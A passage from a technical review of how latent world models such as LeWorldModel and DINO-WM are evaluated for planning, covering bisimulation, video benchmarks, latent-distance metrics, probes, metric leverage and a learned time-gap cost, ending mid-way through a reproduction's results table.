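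PokeWorld doesn't test latent distance, however. A planner's goal is usually a single image, which can't show an object's mass, so mass affects the planner only through the forecasts.

### The same task with a different background

*JEPA-Bisim* tests the reverse case, in which the dynamics stay the same and the picture changes. Its method builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as the same if they lead to the same outcomes. For example, a ball at a given spot in a maze is in the same state whether the floor has a checkerboard pattern or a colour gradient, because the floor's appearance doesn't affect how the ball moves.

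A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

$$d(x,y) = |r(x) - r(y)| + \gamma\, W\bigl(P(x), P(y)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $P(x)$ is the distribution of states that follow $x$ under a given policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each state has only one possible successor, $W$ is the distance between the two successors.

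Recordings for planning usually contain no rewards, so *JEPA-Bisim* leaves out the equation's reward term. Without that term, the equation also holds if every distance is zero, so the method needs a regulariser to prevent collapse. The method adds a small encoder on top of a frozen DINOv2 to reduce each image patch from 384 numbers to 32, and trains this encoder so that the distance between two states matches the discounted distance between their predicted successors.

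The tests changed the background in four ways or added coloured dots that moved through the maze without touching the ball. The bisimulation model saw none of these changes during training. These are the success rates in PointMaze, from 50 pairs of start and goal in each condition:

| Picture at test time | DINO-WM | DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | With bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 82% | 78% |
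| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |

With 50 trials, differences of a few points could be chance, and so could the apparent improvement from 78% to 86% under a large colour change. The gap between 48% and 78% is probably too large to be chance. Training on varied backgrounds protected fully against milder changes but only partly against stronger ones.

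In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. With the original background, the bisimulation model scored 36% against DINO-WM's 48%. Averaged over the five changes, it scored about 33% against DINO-WM's 25%.

A drop in success under a new background shows that the system depends on appearance, but not which part of it does. The changed pixels could distort the latent distances, or they could give the predictor embeddings unlike those it was trained on. Stable success shows that the system tolerates the change, though bisimulation may not be the only reason. In DINOv2's embeddings of PointMaze, the direction of greatest variation mostly reflects the background and layout, and the regulariser in *JEPA-Bisim* is designed not to preserve such directions. The pretrained features also matter. When the visual encoder was trained from scratch with the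 same method, success fell from 68% to 26% under a large colour change.

A model that ignores every background may still have distances between its representations that don't follow travel time. Bisimulation concerns whether two states behave alike, not how many steps separate them. For example, an encoder could ignore all floor patterns and still place the two sides of TwoRoom's wall close together.

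### Videos in which every frame is noise

In the tests so far, a single picture still shows where things are. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) removed that cue in *Time Blindness*. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos of black-and-white noise, each hiding a word, an object or a moving scene. In the word and object videos, the noise inside the hidden shape scrolls in one direction and the noise around it scrolls in the other. People see the shape as soon as the video plays, and it vanishes when they pause it.

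Six people identified about 98% of the hidden contents, while every video-language model, which answers questions about video, scored 0%. An encoder that processes one frame at a time, as LeWorldModel's does, could not represent the shape in any single embedding. A model can succeed only if some part of it compares frames.

Upadhyay and colleagues checked several explanations for the zeros:

- **Too few frames.** People also scored 0% at one frame per second, and 59% at ten, so a model that samples a video sparsely has no chance. But the four models tested at rates of up to 30 frames per second still scored 0%.
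- **Unfamiliar material.** Two models trained on 400 of the videos for up to 30 passes, and neither got any test video right.
- **An impossible task.** A standard algorithm for tracking motion can find the borders between regions that move differently. With these borders drawn onto the frames, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 51.5% and GPT-4o 59.1%, though both stayed below 4% on moving scenes.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from extracting patterns in time. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because 400 videos is a small training set. The encoders may also discard the exact arrangement of the speckles, which is rarely useful in ordinary pictures. Later layers would then have nothing to compare, even if they could compare frames.

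Passing the test would show that a model can detect motion without help from appearance, but not that it has learned any dynamics, since the motion-tracking algorithm finds the borders without using any information about how objects behave.

The project page, *SpookyBench* (2026), lists scores of 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. These are the newest models with published scores, but both are already old in late 2026, so the results may not hold for current models.

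Tests with recognisable images can check for the same weakness by shuffling the frames. If a model does as well with shuffled frames, it didn't need their order. *TimeBlind* (2026) used this to check its own questions. GPT-5 answered 49.6% of them correctly with shuffled frames and 52.2% with a single frame, where guessing gives 50%. So GPT-5, at least, couldn't answer the questions from the look of individual frames. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) similarly subtracts a model's score on 16 shuffled frames from its score on the same frames in order. Its benchmark covers both geometry and physics, and on the mechanics and motion tests, the average accuracy of eleven models ranged from 38% on swinging and oscillating objects to 54% on balance scales.

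### Colour against shape

A test can also force a model to choose between two visible attributes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, did this with video generators, which produce the rest of a video from its first frames. They trained their own models on videos of simulated objects moving at constant speed. In one experiment, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. The researchers then gave the model three frames of a blue ball.

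Under the simulator's rules, a blue ball should stay a ball, but the model turned it into a blue square. It also turned red squares into red balls, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. When colour conflicted with size, the objects kept their colour and changed size in all 202 tests. Across all six pairs of attributes, the order of priority was colour, size, velocity, shape. A ball whose colour and speed had never occurred together would therefore change speed, although no force acted on it.

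Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate the most similar training video instead of learning general rules. Other experiments support this interpretation. The largest model in their main comparison, trained on three million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. When the training set contained fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed for no reason.

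Objects that kept all their attributes would have been good evidence of a general rule, but the failure is harder to interpret. In the training videos, every object kept its shape, but colour also predicted shape perfectly, so both rules fitted the data. The order of priority may also depend on the values chosen for each attribute. A circle covers 79% of a square of the same width, so drawing the wrong shape changes only about a fifth of the square's pixels, while drawing the wrong colour changes all of them. A generator whose loss reflects differences in the picture might favour colour for that reason alone. Kang and colleagues compared only one pair of extreme values for speed and one for size, and a smaller contrast might have produced a different order.

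More varied training helped in a different experiment, where the models had to handle new combinations of familiar objects falling and colliding. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%.

### Later video generators

Newer tests check whether a generator follows physical conditions that contradict what usually happens in videos. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a first frame and a description that specified gravity, friction or initial speed. To estimate the gravity in a generated video, they replayed the scene in a simulator at many gravity settings and chose the one that best matched the motion. On correct videos, this method was off by 3.6%.

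The generated motion hardly depended on the requested gravity. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When the description specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the motion in a video from MiniMax-H3 matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s². Measures of visual similarity did not reveal the problem, and a video that only repeated the first frame scored better on them than all ten models.

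The benchmark also has pairs of videos in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, and a slower one doesn't. The best model got both outcomes right in at most 42% of the pairs that could be judged, although the descriptions often included the expected result.

A model could fail these tests because it doesn't connect the number in the text with the motion, even if it can produce the right motion. This is plausible because training on the benchmark's simulated videos reduced the errors, including for types of interaction not in the training data, and adding a component that encodes the numbers reduced them further.

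In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the physical condition more directly. They adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, and supplied the ceiling's movement both as numbers and as a video. The training loss contained no physics. Halfway through some test videos, they halved, replaced or stopped the shaking. Until then, the lamp moved as it would have without the change, so a model that copied a familiar video would have continued it wrongly. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately.

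Five of the six models also learned that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. The period grows by 7.1% between swings of 10 and 60 degrees. The terms that produce this difference account for less than 1% of the lamp's squared movement in the training videos, so the models could have ignored them with little added error.

However, most of the models could apply this knowledge only when the input included motion. When the researchers gave the models a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees before its release, only Wan produced the right swing, in three of four attempts. Hunyuan kept the lamp still, but it continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of a real one ending in the same position. A test with only the still frame would have suggested that Hunyuan had never learned how a pendulum moves.

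These results show that training on video alone can teach a model more than how motion looks. They don't overturn those of Kang and colleagues, who trained much smaller models from scratch and tested speeds and sizes outside the training range. The lamp models started from large pretrained generators and learned one type of system. Appearance was a poor guide to which model had learned the most. Hunyuan and Cosmos, another of the six, did better than Wan on a standard measure of visual similarity, but Wan's lamp was closer to the correct position.

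## How is reliance on appearance measured, and which measures mislead?

Most studies measure a trained model's embeddings without changing the environment, as teleporters do, or the images, as altered backgrounds do. They draw heatmaps of latent distance, correlate that distance with travel time, fit probes, or score how straight the paths of embeddings are. A model that follows appearance can do well on all four measures.

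### Heatmaps and other pictures

A heatmap of latent distance, like those from Teleported-PointMaze, shows where the distance is wrong. In the TwoRoom maps of You and colleagues, values are low around the goal, as they should be, but also in separate patches far away. In every failed run, the dot got stuck in one region for the rest of the attempt. The rank correlation of −0.17 indicates a problem, but not where the planner will get stuck.

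A heatmap shows distances to only one goal, and some goals can hide a model's reliance on appearance. On open floor around the goal, the map looks right whether distance follows appearance or travel time. The area just across a wall is more informative, because positions there look close to the goal but take longer to reach. Colours can also mislead if each map has its own scale, because a model whose distances hardly vary will then look as good as any other. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) avoids both problems in TwoRoom by using nine reference positions and one colour scale for all models. A full map also requires a state with only two variables. For an arm and a block, researchers have to fix most of the variables, and the map may change with the values they choose.

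Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings are more likely to mislead. You et al. plotted the same TwoRoom embeddings with five methods and correlated distances in each plot with distances in the arena. Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP, which build the plot from each embedding's nearest neighbours, had correlations of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.92, and their plots clearly show two rooms. Principal component analysis had a correlation of 0.52. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all straight-line distances, had a correlation of 0.32 and folded the arena onto itself. Because the planner uses straight-line distance, the folded plot is the better guide to the planner's behaviour.

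Measures based on shared neighbours have the same weakness, since close neighbours usually look alike and are close in time. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared world models by how often a state had the same neighbours in each. They found this similarity was partly independent of success at planning. Their frozen encoders already shared neighbours before any predictor was trained on transitions, so they measured the raw encoders as a baseline.

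### When looks and time agree

A rank correlation covers many pairs of states at once, but looks and time agree for most pairs, so a high value can come from either. Suppose a researcher finds these correlations in a set of pairs (the numbers are invented):

- latent distance with temporal distance: 0.80
- latent distance with visual distance: 0.90
- temporal distance with visual distance: 0.85

The first number looks like good evidence that the model follows the dynamics. However, a latent distance made up of visual distance and random noise would already have a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 with time. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing the part of latent and temporal distance that visual distance predicts. With $L$, $T$ and $V$ for the latent, temporal and visual distances, it is

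$$r_{LT\cdot V} = \frac{r_{LT} - r_{LV}\,r_{TV}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LV}^2)(1-r_{TV}^2)}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.765}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.2775}} \approx 0.15$$

Swapping time and appearance in the same formula gives 0.70. In this example, latent distance follows appearance closely and has little relation to time once appearance is accounted for.

The partial correlation is reliable only if visual distance is measured well. If the measure is noisy, so that its correlations with the other two distances fall by a tenth, to 0.81 and 0.765, the partial correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.48 even though the model has not changed. This is a risk in TwoRoom, where pixel difference stops growing once the two dots no longer overlap, so straight-line distance between the dots is a better control. The formula also assumes linear relationships, so a nonlinear relationship between appearance and time can leave a correlation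 that has nothing to do with the dynamics.

Research on comparing networks has met the same problem. One common method checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding different heavy noise to the weights of an image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a similarity of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version with further training. The random pair scored so high because both networks had inherited the similarities among the images. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part that those similarities predicted, the scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

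Matching is an alternative that needs no formula. Singh grouped same-room and cross-wall pairs in TwoRoom by straight-line distance, so the two images in each pair differed in appearance by roughly the same amount within a group. The average of 4% combines different results at different distances. Squared latent distance was 13% smaller across the wall for pairs 20 to 40 units apart, but 2% larger for pairs 80 to 100 units apart. For the network trained on time gaps, estimates were 16% to 29% larger across the wall in every group.

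A large number of pairs can make results from either method look more precise than they are. For example, 120 positions form 7,140 pairs, and one badly placed embedding affects 119 of them. Researchers should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling positions rather than pairs.

### Near and far pairs

One correlation for all pairs can also hide opposite results at different distances. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, trained embeddings on random walks through OGBench's large maze. The training resembles temporal contrastive learning, but the model also receives a horizon, the number of steps between the two states it must match. Each state therefore has a different embedding at each horizon. Kong and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between latent distance and shortest-path distance, separately for pairs at most eight steps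 apart and for the rest:

| Horizon in steps | Near pairs | Far pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At horizon 1, the model only has to recognise states that are one step apart. States 20 and 60 steps away are both out of reach in one step, so training does not push the model to place one farther off than the other. At long horizons, the walker's position carries less detail about where it started. Kong and colleagues describe this loss with the eigenvalues of the random walk. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ fades by a factor of $\lambda^\tau$ after $\tau$ steps. A pattern that distinguishes corners of a room might have an eigenvalue of 0.9, and one that distinguishes two rooms joined by a narrow door might have 0.999. After 16 steps, 19% of the first pattern and 98% of the second remain. After 256 steps, the first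 has practically vanished, but 77% of the second remains. After 4,096 steps, the second has also faded, to 2%.

In a large maze most pairs are far apart, so a single correlation over all pairs would make the embedding at horizon 256 look excellent and hide its poor performance on nearby pairs. The table does not show whether these embeddings follow appearance or time, because straight-line distance and path length often agree within eight steps, and Kong and colleagues do not report how well straight-line distance scores on the same pairs.

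LeWorldModel in TwoRoom resembles the embedding at horizon 1. In Singh's reproduction, the correlation between latent distance and straight-line distance was 0.67 for pairs less than 20 units apart, 0.18 between 20 and 40 units, and at most 0.12 beyond that. Correlations are lower within narrow groups because the distances vary little, but the group averages show the same pattern. Mean latent distance rose from 15.9 in the nearest group to 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, then stayed between 19.9 and 20.7 at greater distances.

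The planner and the goals determine which distances matter. Singh compared four trained models on goals 100 steps away. Their rank correlations over all pairs were 0.42, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.87, and they reached 14%, 26%, 66% and 80% of the goals. In Ren and colleagues' U-shaped maze, however, the method with the lowest overall correlation planned best, and its correlation was high only for pairs within one cell. Neither result establishes the cause. Singh had only one copy of each model, and the two models that reached the most goals also had a different training set-up.

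### Ranking the next actions

A planner compares the outcomes of several actions with one goal, which is a different task from ranking random pairs of states. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the planner's task directly on simulated robot arms. At points along an expert's demonstration, the world model predicted the outcomes of the expert's next five control steps and of 100 random alternatives. They counted how many random sequences had a predicted outcome closer to a later frame of the demonstration than the expert's, and called the ranking reliable if at most 10% did. With five frozen encoders, it was reliable only for frames up to five or ten steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

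Yet the latent distance to the goal fell almost steadily along the same demonstrations. A graph of this fall is often used to show that a latent space is good for planning, but it includes only the expert's actions, so it cannot show that poor actions would have scored about as well.

A model can also fail to rank actions correctly for reasons other than a visual shortcut. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact, and replaced latent distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away but 41% with targets twenty steps away, close to the learned model's 40% at twenty. A short plan can end before a necessary detour, such as one around a wall, brings the hand or objects closer to their targets. Running the test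 with the true distance shows how much of the failure would occur with any encoder.

### Probes

The embedding may contain the right information even when latent distance is a poor guide. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that networks can represent the same inputs equally well for practical purposes and still have quite different patterns of similarity. Probes test for the information directly. In Singh's TwoRoom model, a linear probe recovered the dot's position with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, even though the correlation between latent and straight-line distance was only 0.43 over all pairs.

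A high probe score for position is weak evidence that a model has learned dynamics, because the dot's position is visible in every picture and an encoder that only recorded appearance would also score well. Probing for something that no single picture shows, such as drag in PokeWorld, is more informative. Probing an untrained copy of the network also helps, because it shows how much of the score comes from the picture rather than from training.

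*Latent geometry of world models* (Černý, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University, found the same split in DreamerV1, an older world model trained partly to reconstruct its input. In simple grid mazes, the model's memory state encoded the agent's position almost linearly, but straight-line distance between states did not reliably match true distance. In the larger PointMaze, this distance signal mostly disappeared, while information about time remained. DreamerV1 is trained very differently from LeWorldModel, so the gap between readable positions and usable distances is not specific to JEPAs.

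### Metric leverage

A probe can multiply a faint signal until it is as large as needed. Latent distance has no such adjustable weights, so a feature affects it only in proportion to how much it varies in the embedding. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, call this influence metric leverage. They divide the latent space into perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently enough to have no correlation. If the coordinate $c_j$ along direction $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings is

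$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c_j - c_j')^2\right] = 2\lambda_j$$

because the two coordinates have the same mean and their variances add. The direction's share of squared latent distance is therefore $\lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$.

Suppose that 2 of an embedding's 192 coordinates record an object's position and the other 190 record unrelated things. Let all of them follow independent normal distributions, and let the position coordinates have $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of the others. A linear probe recovers the position perfectly for any $\alpha$ above zero. From a proof by Hu and colleagues, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in position is

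$$\left(1 + \frac{190}{2\alpha^4}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With equal spread ($\alpha = 1$), which LeWorldModel's regulariser encourages, position has 1% of the leverage and the correlation is 0.10. The correlation rises to 0.90 when $\alpha$ is about 4.5. Position then has only about 17% of the leverage, which is enough because the contributions of 190 unrelated coordinates largely average out.

Hu and colleagues used this idea to design SCALE, a version of LeWorldModel with an extra training loss. The loss is one minus the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the true state (for example, object positions and angles). For comparison, they trained another version with a small extra network that predicts the same state from the embedding. This should make the state easy for a probe to read without increasing its influence on latent distances.

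It did so in the hardest case. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the average probe score rose from 0.81 to 0.99 with state prediction, but the rank correlation between latent distance and state distance only rose from 0.00 to 0.03. SCALE had the same probe score, 0.99, and a correlation of 0.56. These are the correlations and planning success rates, averaged over five search budgets:

| Task | Correlation: LeWorldModel | With state prediction | SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | With state prediction | SCALE |
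|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher (two-link arm) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

Better distances helped in every task, but large gains in correlation often brought only small gains in success, and in PushT state prediction did slightly better. The correlation predicted success poorly across different kinds of model. DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder, had a correlation of 0.70 in PushT, but its success rate of 51.7% was lower than LeWorldModel's and its predictions were much less accurate.

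SCALE's correlations are also not evidence that it follows the dynamics. In TwoRoom, the true state is the dot's position, so state distance is measured in a straight line, even through the wall, and it matches how different the pictures look. An encoder that followed travel time perfectly would score below 1 on this measure. DINO-WM had the highest score in TwoRoom, 0.85, although its encoder had never seen a transition. The same calculation would test for dynamics if it used shortest-path distance instead of state distance and also controlled for appearance.

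### Curvature scores

The usual straightness score averages the cosine from the curvature loss over a path, so it is 1 for a straight path. It measures the shape of recorded paths, not which states are close to a goal. An encoder that tracked only a shadow moving steadily across the floor could score close to 1.

Averages also hide reversals. Suppose a path of eleven equal steps goes straight ahead for six and straight back for five. Nine of its ten angles have a cosine of 1 and the other has a cosine of −1, so its average cosine is 0.80. A path that turns by 40 degrees at every step averages 0.77. The first path counts as straighter even though it ends one step from where it began.

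Something similar happened in the cube task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, compared LeWorldModel with two models of their own. One learned to predict the action between two frames, and the other also learned to predict the physical state:

| Model | Straightness | Directions holding 95% of movement | Success |
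|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17 | 74% |
| Action prediction | 0.62 | 30.2 | 85% |
| Action and state prediction | 0.55 | 32.8 | 87% |

The straightest model had the lowest success. Its embeddings moved in fewer directions, and the paths were mostly straight with a few near-reversals. With fewer directions, successive steps are more likely to point the same way or the opposite way, which can produce a high average straightness. LeWorldModel's 74% comes from its original paper, and Liu and colleagues measured straightness on a different copy, but copies trained by Hu and colleagues also stayed well below 85% in a similar test. The comparison does not show that straightness lowers success, because the training objectives differ in other ways.

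Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, compared straightness with success across many model checkpoints from separate training runs. The rank correlation was 0.38 in PushT, −0.81 in Reacher and −0.74 in TwoRoom. Because the sign changes between tasks, straightness cannot be used to choose a model for a new task. The accuracy of a probe for physical state did better, with correlations of 0.38, 0.65 and 0.71 in the same order. Their own score, which combines prediction accuracy, the effect of actions on predictions, and the planner's tendency to exploit errors, reached 0.84, 0.72 and 0.83. A high score does not rule out reliance on appearance, however, because the score predicts success, and a model that follows appearance can succeed when the goals are easy.

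### A minimum set

A study that claims a model follows the dynamics should report at least the following:

1. The correlation of latent distance with shortest-path distance, in the direction of travel, for near and far pairs separately. Logged time gaps are a substitute only where nobody can calculate the shortest path.
2. The partial correlation given visual distance, using more than one measure of visual distance, such as the positions of visible objects and the distances from a frozen image encoder.
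3. A comparison of pairs that look equally far apart but differ in travel time, such as pairs within a room and across a wall.
4. The same three results for an untrained copy of the encoder and for a general-purpose image encoder. Neither has learned the environment's dynamics, so a trained model has to beat both.
5. A probe score together with the leverage of the directions that the probe uses, if the study makes any claim about what the embedding contains.
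6. A ranking of candidate actions for goals within and beyond the planning horizon, repeated with exact predictions and shortest-path distance.

Heatmaps help find where a distance fails, and straightness is worth reporting with its lowest values and the number of directions in which the embeddings move. All results should cover several trained copies and several sets of test cases. In Wu and colleagues' VIScore experiments, LeWorldModel reached 57% of PushT goals 50 steps away on the usual test cases, but averaged 44% over three new sets. This 13-point difference is larger than SCALE's gain in any of the five tasks.

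## When planning fails, are the dynamics missing or merely unused?

Probes can read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's TwoRoom embeddings almost perfectly, yet the planner misses many goals. Maes and colleagues noticed in their original results that their model reached fewer goals than PLDM, the older JEPA of Sobal and colleagues, although position was at least as easy to read from its embeddings as from PLDM's. They suspected the predictor or the planning procedure. Later experiments changed one part of the system at a time to find out which was responsible.

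### Two directions out of 192

Li and colleagues tested three trained copies of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom on 40 pairs of start and goal. Half the goals were in the starting room and half were across the wall, at similar straight-line distances. The planner had 50 actions to bring the dot within 16 pixels of the goal. When it minimized squared latent distance, it succeeded in 1.7% of cases. A larger search did not help, and one copy stayed at 2.5% when the planner drew 1,000 sequences per round for 20 rounds instead of 300 for 10.

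They then changed only the planner's cost function. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an $R^2$ of 0.998 and a typical error of 1.8 pixels. When the planner used this probe to decode the predicted and goal positions and scored each plan by the straight-line distance between them, success rose to 94.2%.

To find out how much position contributes to latent distance, Li and colleagues used a projection. The probe calculates the horizontal position as a weighted sum of the embedding's 192 numbers plus a constant, and the vertical position as a second such sum. Each set of weights defines a direction in the latent space, and together the two directions span a plane. Moving an embedding at right angles to this plane changes neither decoded coordinate. If the matrix $W$ has the two sets of weights as its rows, the projection onto the plane is

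$$P = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W$$

The factor in the middle corrects for the lengths of the two directions and the angle between them. In the simplest case, where the probe reads horizontal position from the first number alone and vertical position from the second, $P$ keeps those two numbers and sets the other 190 to zero.

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding. By Pythagoras' theorem, the planner's cost is the sum of a part in the plane and a part at right angles to it:

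$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert P\delta \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)\delta \rVert^2$$

The two directions that encode position made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the full distance, less than the 1% or so they would supply if all 192 directions counted equally. Planning reached 90.8% of goals when it used the distance along those two directions alone, but only 1.7% when it used either the other 190 directions or the full distance.

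A small calculation shows why such a share is too low. Suppose position contributes 0.6 to a squared distance of 100. A plan that halves the remaining distance to the goal reduces this contribution to 0.15 and the total to 99.55. A half-percent variation in the other directions is enough to hide that progress. Hu and colleagues describe this low metric leverage in a model where its effect on planning is very large.

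The result held when Li and colleagues refitted the probe without any recording that supplied a start or goal (89.2%). For each case, they also scored a fixed set of 300 random action sequences in different ways. In one copy of the model, the rank correlation with the route length remaining after a sequence was 0.018 for latent distance and 0.860 for decoded position.

None of this shows that the encoder had learned the dynamics, since position is visible in every picture and straight-line distance does not account for the wall. The fix replaced latent distance with a purely visual measure, and planning improved greatly. The original problem was therefore mainly weighting, and "visual shortcut" describes it poorly.

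Planning usually failed even when the start and goal were in the same room. On a second set of 100 cases, with routes of 120 to 205 pixels, planning with latent distance reached 10% of goals in the same room and 4% across the wall. PLDM reached 4% in the same room and 61% across the wall, the opposite of what a distance that does not account for walls should produce.

A cost that ignores the wall can still guide the dot through the door because the planner looks 25 steps ahead. In searches with a good cost, the best first plan brought the dot about 128 pixels closer to the goal along the shortest route. A single plan can therefore often pass through the door, and the cost only has to be lower when the dot ends up nearer the goal.

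### A network trained on time gaps

Li and colleagues' own remedy, the trajectory reachability model (TRM), does not need true positions. It is a small network that receives two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ from the same recording, along with their difference and the absolute value of that difference. It learns to estimate the logged time gap:

$$m(z_i, z_j) \approx |t_i - t_j|$$

The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and trains on 100,000 pairs whose gaps range from one step to the length of a whole recording. During planning, $m$ replaces squared latent distance. The encoder, predictor and search method stay the same.

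These are the success rates on the 100 longer trips, averaged over three copies of LeWorldModel:

| Planning cost | What it learned from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | Nothing further | 7.0% |
| Each coordinate rescaled to equal spread | Embeddings | 3.3% |
| Each coordinate given a learned weight | True route lengths | 21.3% |
| Position directions only | True positions | 92.7% |
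| TRM | Logged time gaps | 96.7% |
| TRM with shuffled labels | Time gaps assigned to the wrong pairs | 0.0% |
| Same network as TRM | True route lengths | 99.3% |

Shuffling the labels kept the network and the pairs but broke the link between each pair and its label, so the gain must come from the time gaps. Reweighting single coordinates helped little, presumably because the position directions combine many coordinates. TRM also raised PLDM's success rate from 32.7% to 84.0%.

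TRM needed training pairs with long gaps. On the first set of 40 cases, it reached 97.5% of goals after training on gaps of every length, but 36.7% after training on the same number of pairs with gaps of at most 50 steps. Training on short gaps, like training on the short horizons that Kong and colleagues tested, does little to teach a network to rank one distant state ahead of another.

The same approach worked in TopoNav, a grid of 29 by 29 cells with two dividing walls. One wall has its only opening near the top and the other near the bottom, so the agent has to zigzag. TRM raised success from 15.0% to 87.5%, while a planner that knew the exact route lengths reached 95.6%. TopoNav's recordings make the task easier because every trip follows a shortest path, so the logged time between two states equals the temporal distance between them.

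### Where the information about the wall comes from

TRM trained on trips in which the dot had to go round by the door, so it could learn about the wall from those trips. It needs only the dot's position from the embedding, and an encoder that recorded nothing else could support the same result. TRM's success therefore does not establish that the frozen embeddings already contained the dynamics and only needed a better reading.

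If TRM learns the layout from its training pairs, the choice of pairs should matter, and it does. Li and colleagues first tested this with a network trained on true route lengths. When every training state was at least 95 pixels from the nearest door, the planner reached no goals. When half the states were within 70 pixels of a door, it reached every goal. In both cases, about half the training pairs had one state on each side of the wall, so such pairs were not enough without states near the door.

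With logged time gaps as labels, the contrast was smaller. Success was 7% with training states far from the door and 60% with more states near it. Most of this gain came from goals in the same room, where success rose from 2% to 94%, compared with 12% to 26% for goals across the wall. Excluding states near the door also removes training data from the middle of the arena, which may matter as much as the doorway itself.

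In another test, the door or the whole wall was moved after training. The network trained on true route lengths reached 70% of goals with the door in one new place, 44% with it in another, and none with the whole wall rotated. This suggests that the network had stored the original layout in its weights, though the encoder may also have produced unreliable embeddings for the unfamiliar pictures.

The embedding holds more information about position than the two probe directions do. Only the dot varies in TwoRoom, so the other directions must also depend on its position, in a more complicated way. When Li and colleagues removed the two position directions from the differences they gave TRM, it still ranked action sequences almost as well, with rank correlations with the true remaining distance of 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the full difference. The 0.5% to 0.7% is therefore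 the share of the directions that a linear probe uses, not of all the information about position.

A policy trained to choose actions directly from the frozen embeddings, without a planner or a latent distance, completed 84.7% of the longer trips. So the embeddings were sufficient for the task in at least two quite different systems. But both systems had learned from recorded transitions, so it is still unclear how much of the dynamics the encoder itself had learned.

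The fault mattered only for distant goals. With goals 25 steps away, planning with latent distance reached 82% to 96% success in seven other copies of LeWorldModel. TRM did not reliably raise success in any of them, and it lowered success by 30 points in a copy taken early in training. Outside navigation, TRM's best scores were 94.0% compared with 88.7% on a two-link arm, and 11.0% compared with 6.7% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

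### An independent reproduction

If latent distance does not account for the wall, goals across it should be harder to reach than goals at the same distance in the same room. Singh set out to test this after an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper appeared. Working alone, Singh rewrote LeWorldModel from the paper and the released code and trained four models for a total of about $24.

The pre-registered test used 110 pairs of cases. Each pair had one goal in the same room and one across the wall, with straight-line distances that typically differed by 0.02 units. A simple program that knew the true layout reached all 220 goals within the step limit, so none was impossible.

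The 39-point advantage for same-room goals came from the first of three runs:

| Run | Same room | Across the wall | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) |
| First model, actions rescaled | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) |
| Model with corrected training | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 (−16.4 to 3.7) |

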